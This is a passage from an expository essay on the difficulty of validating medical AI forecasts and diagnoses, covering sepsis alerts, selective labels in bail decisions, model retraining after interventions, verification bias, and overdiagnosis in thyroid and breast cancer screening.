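Evidence on other models does not show that longer horizons make sepsis forecasts less accurate. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies. The average AUROC was 0.93 for models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead and 0.89 for those with shorter horizons, but the studies varied too much to show that either group was better. Lee and colleagues expect a similar model in a new setting to have an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.98. Most of the studies used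 old records, and several reused the same public data. Some of the review's authors work for AITRICS, a Korean company.

### Alerts that change who counts as having sepsis

A live alert can affect its own measured accuracy in two opposite ways. It can prevent sepsis and so look like a false alarm. It can also lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, those orders can cause her to be recorded as having sepsis and the alert to be counted as correct.

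Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy in the second way. They think a large effect is unlikely, because the rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change significantly after version 2 arrived and because version 1 had already been sending alerts there. The steady rate is weak reassurance, because the total would also stay the same if the alerts prevented 20 cases and added 20 doubtful ones.

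Dutta and colleagues' silent test is a better check because alerts that nobody sees can neither prevent sepsis nor prompt an order. The positive predictive value was 20% at 60% sensitivity, and the AUROC was 0.89. Both figures fall within the ranges that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts. There is therefore no sign of a large distortion, though differences between the hospitals could hide a small one.

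Only the prevention of sepsis is peculiar to forecasts, because a diagnostic program can also change what doctors record.

### Whether alerts save lives

These accuracy figures don't measure whether patients do better when doctors see the alerts. One randomised trial tested version 1 in an emergency department. According to Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control, it included 598 patients, and those whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics after an average of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the rest. MetroHealth, the Cleveland health system that ran the trial, says the patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. But the system notified a pharmacist as well as flagging the patient's record, so some of the improvement may be due to the pharmacist. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of version 1, by Burgin and colleagues, that found no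 improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have been identifying more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. If alerts lead doctors to record another 60 mild cases, and all 60 patients survive, the odds of death fall by 43%, from 20:80 to 20:140, even though the alerts saved no lives.

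A larger study, published in 2022, followed a different alert system, TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients were less likely to die in hospital if a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, and staff may have responded fastest to patients with obvious sepsis, who could have had better prospects for reasons that the adjustment missed. Because all these patients had received an alert, the comparison measures the benefit of responding quickly rather than of having the system.

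The strongest evidence comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, with results published in December 2024. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design. The alert system ran on all 45 wards for the first two months with its alerts hidden. The researchers then made the alerts visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until all the wards had them.

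Critical Care Reviews summarises the results for 60,055 admissions. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

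The adjustment matters because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, during the covid-19 pandemic. In the group with alerts, 11.8% of patients had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. If sicker patients arrived later, the alerts could have had a benefit even though death rates were equal. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the evidence for it depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

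The alerts may also have caused harm. Patients in the alert group were more likely to start dialysis or similar treatment for kidney failure, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* suggests that changes in antibiotic use may explain both. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also increased, although actual arrests may not have.

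SCREEN avoided the dispute over definitions by counting deaths among all patients on a ward, whether or not anyone thought they had sepsis. Its alert used no machine learning and appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within twelve hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Because these are signs that a patient may already be seriously ill, SCREEN did not test a forecast in the usual sense. The trial supports telling staff promptly about deteriorating patients, but it did not test whether a model that warns them hours earlier would save more lives.

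## Training and retraining on outcomes that decisions have changed

Doctors' decisions affected the first Epic Sepsis Model through its inputs, which included antibiotics. Their decisions can also change the outcomes that a forecasting model learns from. In the 1990s Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared several machine-learning methods for forecasting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

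The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described the records correctly, though doctors regard asthma as a reason to worry about a pneumonia patient. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that 20% of patients with both conditions would die on an ordinary ward and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die on the ward. If everyone with asthma goes to intensive care, asthma appears to halve the risk of death. If a hospital relied on this forecast and sent the patients with asthma home, 20 or more in every 100 might die instead of five.

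More records of the same kind would not correct the error. External validation at another hospital with the same habit would not reveal it, because the 5% would be accurate there too. That figure reflects outcomes under the old treatment policy, so it is wrong for the decision the forecast is supposed to inform.

The most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could see what it had learned, and it might have contained the asthma rule or others like it. The researchers judged it too risky to use on patients and preferred a simpler model. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that shows each input's contribution separately. It was about as accurate as the more opaque methods and showed the same asthma pattern, which doctors could remove by hand.

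This only works if someone notices the problem. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, whereas a misleading pattern in an obscure blood test might be mistaken for a discovery. Deleting asthma from the inputs may not be enough, since a model could pick up the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

This error would not arise in a model that diagnoses pneumonia, because intensive care can change whether a patient survives but not whether she had pneumonia when she arrived.

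### Outcomes that nobody sees

The pneumonia records contained an outcome for every patient, but when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have offended or missed the court date if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Judges release the people who seem safe, partly based on things that never enter the records, so released defendants are not a random sample. If judges jail most young defendants and release only those who come to court with a supportive family, a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk that young defendants pose.

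Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to get round this problem. Their approach relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing many more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 150 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 offend. Researchers know what happened to all 900, so they can use an algorithm to pick out the 200 riskiest and treat them as jailed. If 80 of those 200 offended, then 70 of the other 700 did. Following the algorithm would have meant jailing as many people as the strict judge did, with 30 fewer of those released offending.

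In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The comparison between judges assumes that their cases are alike, which isn't true if the court sends the more serious ones to the strict judge. It also assumes that the judges affect what defendants do only by releasing or jailing them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a more complicated process, in which a judge may set bail and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. A lenient judge might release more people by setting lower amounts. If having less money at stake makes people less likely to return to court, the two judges' released defendants are no longer comparable.

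The method also works only for policies that jail more people than the lenient judge did. Nobody knows how the 100 defendants she jailed would have behaved, and the algorithm might have released some of them. The figure of 70 offenders therefore results from the lenient judge's decisions combined with the algorithm's. To simulate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judges do, researchers have to estimate outcomes that nobody observed.

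Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may also have aims the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity, so an algorithm that prevents more crime overall is not necessarily better by the judges' own standards. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

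A randomised trial can avoid some of these assumptions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score used in American courts. Suppose 2,000 cases are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees recommendations for only one group. Without recommendations, she releases 600 people who don't offend and 150 who do. With them, she releases 590 who don't and 130 who do. The number of people in each group who would not offend if released, N, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both. The judge needlessly jails N − 600 people without recommendations and N − 590 with them. N cancels out when we compare the groups, so the recommendations lead her to jail about ten more people who would not have offended, and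 about 20 more who would have.

The subtraction doesn't work for the score alone, because following it would sometimes have released people whom the judge did not. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, the judge working without recommendations required cash bail in 89 cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. Nobody observed what those defendants would have done on a signature bond. More often, in 20.7% of cases, the judge accepted a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail.

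If no such trial exists, researchers can try to fill in the missing outcomes. A common correction gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requires every kind of case to have some realistic chance of release, but some defendants are not eligible for bail. Similarly, if every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain nobody with asthma who stayed on the ward.

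*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which is to assume a bad outcome whenever different decision makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This assumption is only as good as their shared judgment. In coma prognosis, it would mean assuming that a patient could not have recovered if doctors consistently gave up on similar patients. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

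Diagnostic models also have missing labels when doctors give the reference test only to patients they suspect of having the disease. But each untested patient either had the disease or didn't, and a prompt biopsy could have shown which. Once a judge has jailed a defendant, no test can show how that person would have behaved if released.

### Retraining a successful model

A model that works well creates the same problem for its successor. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. The warnings of low blood pressure appeared to deteriorate in this way when doctors acted on them. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response, and recommend modelling the treatments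 together with the outcome and monitoring the model while doctors use it.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed…* that they agreed about the problem but thought the proposed solution was insufficient. A doctor deciding whether to intervene wants to know the patient's risk without treatment, which Sperrin and colleagues call the "treatment-naïve" risk. Including treatment among a model's inputs may not be enough to estimate it.

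Suppose, to change the pneumonia example, that intensive care halves every patient's risk of death but doctors mostly reserve it for severe cases:

| Condition | Patients in intensive care | Deaths | Patients on the ward | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 16 |

A model trained on where each patient was treated, but not on how severe the illness was, would estimate that intensive care makes almost no difference. It would predict a 16% risk of death on the ward for everyone, when the true risk is 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones. If the records include severity, the model can compare cases of the same severity and estimate the risks correctly.

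Treatment that begins after the forecast is harder to handle. A doctor may prescribe a drug for high blood pressure, and the drug then lowers the readings that guide the next prescription. Leaving these later readings out of a model mixes up the drug's effect with the reason for prescribing it, while simply adding them as inputs hides part of the drug's benefit. Sperrin and colleagues say that ordinary regression is inadequate here and specialist causal methods are necessary. They had published one such method in 2018, for patients who start treatment between the forecast and the outcome. These methods still need good records of why patients received treatment, and they can't show how a kind of patient whom doctors always treat would fare without it.

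Hospitals cannot stop updating their models, because patients and treatments also change for reasons unrelated to the models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an implicit expiry date. Refitting helps when accuracy has fallen because of these changes, but it may do harm when accuracy has fallen because clinicians used the model's predictions to prevent bad outcomes.

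Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed the harmful case in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They call it naive updating when developers fit a new model to recent data and use it to replace the old one, ignoring the old one's influence on the data. The first model estimates the probability of the outcome Y given a patient's characteristics X:

P(Y | X)

The second is trained on patients whose doctors saw the first model's score, ρ₀, so it estimates

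P(Y | X, doctors act on ρ₀)

Once the second model replaces the first, doctors stop seeing ρ₀, so the second model's forecasts apply to a situation that no longer exists.

Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A high forecast risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, and flu becomes rare. A new forecast based on recent cases then puts the risk low, which makes vaccination look unnecessary. The low figure would be right for a diagnosis, because a doctor seeing a vaccinated patient with a cough should take into account that few vaccinated people currently have flu. It is misleading only when someone uses it to decide whether to keep vaccinating.

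Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In one of Liley and colleagues' simulations, a crude model divides people into high-risk and low-risk groups and gives everyone in a group the same probability. Its forecasts differ from the true risks by 0.124 on average. A more flexible replacement has an average error of 0.056 if nobody acts on any forecast, but 0.197 if people act on the crude model first.

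The error rises because the crude model leads to very different care for similar people. The simulation assumes that care is moved from the low-risk group to the high-risk group. Two people just on either side of the dividing line both start with a risk of about 50%. By the simulation's formulas, extra care lowers the risk to about 20% for the person just above the line, while losing care raises it to about 86% for the person just below. The replacement fits a smooth curve to the data, and a smooth curve cannot reproduce such a jump. A hospital comparing errors of 0.124 and 0.197 might keep the crude model, even though that model caused the jump.

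Repeated naive updating may either settle on a score that predicts its own effect or swing between two values, as in the earlier examples of readmissions and traffic. Liley and colleagues add that even a score that settles does not generally lead doctors to use limited resources where they would prevent the most harm.

Updating a model is harmless if nobody acts on its score, for instance when surgeons use it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise, Liley and colleagues suggest recording patients' characteristics several times between the forecast and the outcome, so that developers can model the interventions. Another option is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. These patients' outcomes show what happens without the model, but the patients lose any benefit from it.

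In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York estimated how large these effects might be, using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems. They simulated doctors who acted on forecasts more or less often, with treatments that worked more or less well, and examined three situations:

- A hospital retrained a model that forecasts death after doctors had been acting on it. With sensitivity held at 90%, a single retraining reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%.
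- A hospital built a model that forecasts death after doctors had been acting on a different model, which forecasts kidney injury. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The results for two models matter most for hospitals that run many. If doctors prevent kidney injury, some patients who would have died survive, which changes the records used to forecast death. A developer would then need to know about every model that influenced a patient's care, including those made by other companies. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model's output.

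The ranges are wide because the losses depend on how often doctors act and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulations show that large losses are possible, but not how large they are in practice.

### Scotland's emergency admission score

Scotland has had to deal with the problem across almost its whole population. Since 2006 its health service has used SPARRA, a score that forecasts a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Version 3, introduced in 2012–13, is recalculated monthly, and general practitioners can look up the scores when planning extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4 in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission in Scotland*. They trained it on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already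 see version 3's scores.

Version 4 ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.781. This small difference matters across a whole population. Among the 50,000 people each version scored as highest-risk, version 4 identified about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die. Liley and colleagues counted deaths because the model would otherwise have learned to score people who died suddenly at home as low-risk, which could have drawn care away from similar patients.

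The comparison may make version 4 look better than it is. If doctors kept some of version 3's high-risk patients out of hospital, version 3's forecasts for those patients count as errors. Version 4 was trained on data from the same period, so its forecasts already reflect what doctors did. Where the two scores differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated, but this could be because version 3 was wrong or because doctors had acted on its scores.

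Suppose 1,000 people take a combination of drugs that gives them a 40% risk of an emergency admission. Their doctors see version 3's forecast of 40%, change the prescriptions and reduce the risk to 25%. Version 4, trained on these patients' outcomes, forecasts a 25% risk for people taking the combination. If it replaced version 3, doctors might see 25% and leave the prescriptions alone, resulting in 400 admissions per 1,000 patients instead of 250.

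In principle, doctors could avoid this by acting on version 3 first and then on version 4, which estimates the risk that remains after they have acted on version 3. Liley and colleagues considered that impractical and proposed giving doctors only the higher of the two scores. In the example, doctors would still see 40% and still change the prescriptions. Only 25% of the patients would then go into hospital, so the score would look too high. Across the Scottish data, using the higher score slightly worsened both the AUROC and the calibration, but Liley and colleagues considered this acceptable to avoid underestimating people's risk.

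Using the higher score also keeps version 3's genuine overestimates, so doctors may spend time on patients who don't need extra care. Liley and colleagues could not tell how many of the high scores were mistakes and how many were successes, because version 3 was so widely available that they could not observe what happens without it. A random hold-out group would have helped separate the two.

Health services can reduce the problem by retraining less often. Version 3's formula stayed the same for a decade while the scores changed with people's records, and Public Health Scotland planned to run version 4 the same way. To see whether a fixed model would last, Liley and colleagues trained one on data from before May 2014 and tested it at five dates up to May 2017. Its accuracy did not significantly decline. But doctors had version 3's scores throughout those years, so the test does not show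 how a fixed model performs after doctors start seeing a different score. If doctors adopt the combined score, the data for a fifth version will reflect their responses to it.

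## When a diagnosis is just as hard to check

Scotland's records could not show what would have happened if doctors had ignored version 3 of the score. Diagnostic records have gaps too, because doctors don't look for every disease in every patient and can't always recognise the diseases they do look for.

### Patients who never get the reference test

Doctors usually order a biopsy or an X-ray only when a first test looks suspicious. If researchers judge the first test by these patients alone, they see its false alarms but not the cases it missed. The resulting error is called verification bias.

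*Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* describes an AI-assisted system that used patterned light to screen students for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The system flagged 185 students, and X-rays confirmed scoliosis in 160 of them. It cleared another 4,841. The researchers X-rayed a random 300 of the cleared students and found two more cases.

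| Students counted | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 185 flagged | 160 | 0 | 100% |
| The 185 flagged and the 300 cleared students who had X-rays | 160 | 2 | 98.8% |
| All students, by extrapolation from the 300 | 160 | about 32 | 83.2% |

The last row assumes that the other cleared students had scoliosis as often as the 300 did. That estimate rests on only two cases, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 missed cases to about 116, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 98%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about this situation, in which researchers have found few missed cases. The positive predictive value of 86% needs no correction because every flagged student had an X-ray.

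The bias may have made one of the most familiar cancer tests, which measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, look more accurate than it is. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)* (Merriel, Pocock and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of men with symptoms and found a sensitivity of 93% at the usual cut-off. But in most of the studies reviewed, only men with a raised PSA or an abnormal examination were given biopsies, so Merriel and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower. In an American trial, doctors recommended a biopsy to every man who had reached the end of the study without a cancer diagnosis. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reports a sensitivity of 20.5% in that trial at almost the same cut-off.

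Verification bias does not explain the whole gap, because the trial enrolled healthy men whose PSA was low at the start. A fairer comparison estimates sensitivity in the same men with and without correcting for the missing biopsies. Punglia and colleagues did this, and the correction cut the sensitivity from about 43% to 18% in men under 60, as cited in *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013). Bradley and colleagues caution that the correction method may account for some of the drop.

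Merriel and colleagues point out that even the biopsies could miss a tumour, because the needles sample the prostate more or less at random.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Forecasts of death don't have this bias, because a hospital notices a patient's death whatever the test result was.

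### Labels that depend on judgment

Even when every patient gets the reference test, an expert usually has to interpret it. Suppose two pathologists each classify 90% of tissue samples correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the samples. If researchers treat the first pathologist's answers as the truth, a program that is always right will score 90%, while one that makes all the same mistakes as the pathologist, and no others, will score 100%.

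Taking the majority view of three such pathologists would raise the accuracy of the labels to about 97%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Experts with similar training may misread the same difficult samples, so even a unanimous panel can be wrong.

Checking a forecast requires expert opinion less often than checking a diagnosis does. Elmer and colleagues needed a panel to judge whether comatose patients could have recovered, but only because those patients had died before anyone could find out.

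In much of psychiatry, no independent test, such as a blood test or scan, can confirm a diagnosis. The standard American manual, for example, defines major depression as at least five of nine listed symptoms over two weeks, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. The usual reference standard is a longer, more careful interview about the same symptoms. In field trials for the manual's 2013 edition, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Their agreement on major depression was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For post-traumatic stress disorder, it was 0.67.

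When two clinicians disagree about whether a patient has depression, no biopsy can show who is right. Stricter criteria might help them agree, but a rule can be easy to apply and still pick out the wrong patients, as the competing definitions of sepsis show. A forecast that a patient will attempt suicide within a year at least concerns an event. The rival view, that diagnoses are harder to check than forecasts, is largely correct here. Croft and colleagues make a similar point about chronic fatigue, which they think doctors cannot usefully regard as a disease that a patient either has or lacks.

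### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A diagnosis can also be correct but unnecessary. Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false positive because a second pathologist would confirm the result. *Reconsidering Prostate Cancer Mortality* (2020) reports that more than half of men who die of other causes after age 60 have signs of prostate cancer at autopsy.

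Once doctors have treated a harmless cancer, nobody can show that it was harmless. Suppose surgeons remove small tumours from 100 people, all of whom are alive ten years later. The hospital's records would be the same whether surgery had saved ten of those people or none. Researchers therefore have to look for overdiagnosis in whole populations.

The best-known example is South Korea, which launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became widely available. Park, Oh and colleagues found in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (2016) that thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. Tumours under 2 centimetres accounted for 94% of the rise, and the median tumour size fell from 18 millimetres to 8.

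*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers the peak and the fall that followed. Its rates are for adults and use a different age adjustment, so they aren't directly comparable with Park and colleagues' figures.

| Year | New diagnoses | Diagnoses per 100,000 adults | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
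|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 46.6 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 115.0 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 63.5 | 331 |

Diagnoses nearly tripled in six years, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. About 93% of patients had surgery. Each year, the number of patients who developed damage to the vocal cords or to the glands that control calcium equaled 14% to 21% of new diagnoses.

Steady deaths alone do not prove overdiagnosis. Dangerous thyroid cancers could have become more common while earlier treatment saved just enough patients to keep deaths level. Park and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that better detection explains the whole increase in thyroid cancer outside Korea, because large tumours also became more common in the United States. In Korea, however, tumours of 3 centimetres or more that doctors found because of symptoms did not increase significantly.

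In 2012 the richest fifth of Korean adults had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, but death rates were highest among the poorest. Lung cancer, which Kang and colleagues used for comparison because doctors are less likely to overdiagnose it, was less common among the rich and killed fewer of them. A simpler explanation than higher risk is that rich Koreans were scanned more. If they had really been more prone to dangerous thyroid cancer, better treatment would have had to more than offset the extra risk.

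Thyroid cancer diagnoses fell after 2012, and Korean doctors publicly criticised the scans in 2014. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) worry that doctors may now be missing dangerous cases. Thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

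Some increase in the death rate among patients was inevitable, because if doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the same number of deaths is spread over fewer patients. In Kim and colleagues' data, diagnoses per 100,000 people fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015, which would nearly double the death rate among patients even if no extra patient died. But the rate more than tripled between the 2013 and 2018 groups. Shorter follow-up may explain part of the rest of the increase, because people with advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis and the study followed the 2018 patients for two years at most. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they note that earlier studies found thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population still falling. Doctors may have missed some cases, but these figures are weak evidence that they did.

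The number of diagnoses has since risen again. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, report 35,440 new cases in 2023, compared with 3,407 in 1999.

### The forecast inside a diagnosis

Korean pathologists could be right about the cells they saw and still contribute to a mistake. Patients had surgery because they and their doctors expected the tumours to cause harm if left alone. This expectation is a prediction under intervention, a forecast of what would happen if the patient were not treated. A cancer diagnosis implies such a forecast even if nobody states it, and after surgery there is no way to check whether it was right.

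Someone who thinks diagnoses are easy to check could reply that the pathologist's part of the work was checkable and correct. That is little comfort to a patient who agreed to the operation because of the forecast.

Croft and colleagues want doctors to organise their decisions around prognosis. They blame overdiagnosis partly on "underprognosis", their term for too little research into what happens to people with and without a given diagnosis. A new scan may well change diagnoses, but they want evidence that it also improves patients' lives. Guidelines on statins have already moved towards prognosis. Doctors used to prescribe the drugs to treat high cholesterol, and now prescribe them to people with a high overall risk of heart attack or stroke, whatever combination of factors causes it.

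One of their examples is a study of screening for type 2 diabetes, in which researchers invited some people at risk to be tested and did not invite others. Those found to have diabetes received treatment for their blood pressure and cholesterol as well as their blood sugar. Ten years later, death rates were similar in the two groups. Croft and colleagues suggest that relying on the diagnosis may have limited the benefit, because people just below the cut-off for diabetes received no such treatment, although some of them may have been at high risk of heart disease. Doctors could have included those people by offering treatment according to each person's forecast risk.

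Croft and colleagues admit that their approach has drawbacks. Research on long-term outcomes is slow and expensive. Doctors would probably still sort patients into high, medium and low risk, which brings back the arbitrary cut-offs, and they would have to update each forecast as the patient changed. More of medicine would also face the problems that outcomes take time to appear and that treatment can change them. Those problems already affect any diagnosis that leads to treatment, but researchers can at least test a stated probability.

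### One mammogram, two uses

A routine mammogram can be used to detect cancer or to forecast it, so it allows a closer comparison. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested AI for detecting existing cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

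Researchers could check the positive readings quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Checking the negative readings took much longer, because the researchers had to wait to see which women developed interval cancers after a clear mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, three years after the last woman joined the trial. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of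 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Most studies of AI in breast screening have not checked negative readings so thoroughly. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviewed 13 studies, and only seven had searched a cancer registry for the women whose mammograms were clear.

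Waiting does not give a clear answer either. An interval cancer may have been visible and missed, present but invisible on the mammogram, or not there yet, in which case the diagnosis was right. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who were later found to have interval cancers. They saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases, even though they were now looking for it.

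In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Every interval cancer therefore counts as a miss, and every harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found with AI had been harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

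The actual difference in interval cancers was 0.21 per 1,000, much smaller than the 1.4 extra cancers found. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that would have surfaced later, in which case finding them early could help, but two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish them from cancers that would never have surfaced. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers indicate a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence that they were worth catching early, although the Korean tumours show that small size alone proves little.

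Mirai uses the same kind of image to forecast a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In 2022 its developers published a test of it on 128,793 old mammograms from 62,185 patients at seven hospitals in five countries. A cancer diagnosis followed 3,815 of the mammograms within five years. The developers measured concordance, which resembles the AUROC but accounts for when each cancer appeared. It is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the patient whose cancer came first had the higher score. Concordance ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 across the hospitals.

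Santeramo and colleagues found that Mirai was less accurate on images taken three years before diagnosis. One likely reason is that the five-year test includes cancers that doctors found soon after the mammogram, some of which were probably visible on it. Concordance also doesn't measure calibration, which matters for a product like Clairity Breast that gives patients a percentage.

Overdiagnosis can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial of offering women with high scores an extra scan by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects more cancers than mammography. Suppose a worthless score divides 2,000 women into two equal groups. In each group, 20 women will develop symptoms of breast cancer within five years and another 10 have harmless cancers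 that only MRI can reveal. If only the high-scoring group has MRI, doctors will record 30 cancers in that group and 20 in the other, and the score will look informative.

Both uses of a mammogram therefore need years of follow-up, and overdiagnosis affects both. The remaining difference is that a biopsy can confirm a positive reading in MASAI within weeks, whereas a woman with a high five-year risk and no visible tumour has nothing to biopsy.

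### What a further test can settle

If a safe reference test exists, researchers can check a diagnosis whenever they choose. The Shanghai researchers could have removed most of their uncertainty without waiting by X-raying the other 4,541 cleared students, though they would have needed money and a reason to expose healthy teenagers to radiation.

Many reference tests are too unpleasant or risky to give to everyone. In the American prostate trial, about a third of the men never had a biopsy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots, in which the reference test was angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly so, only 57 had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers checked the diagnosis as they would have checked a forecast, by waiting to see whether signs of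 a clot appeared.

A better test can also create new doubts. Giving MRI scans to a random sample of women with clear mammograms would quickly reveal some missed cancers, but also some harmless ones.

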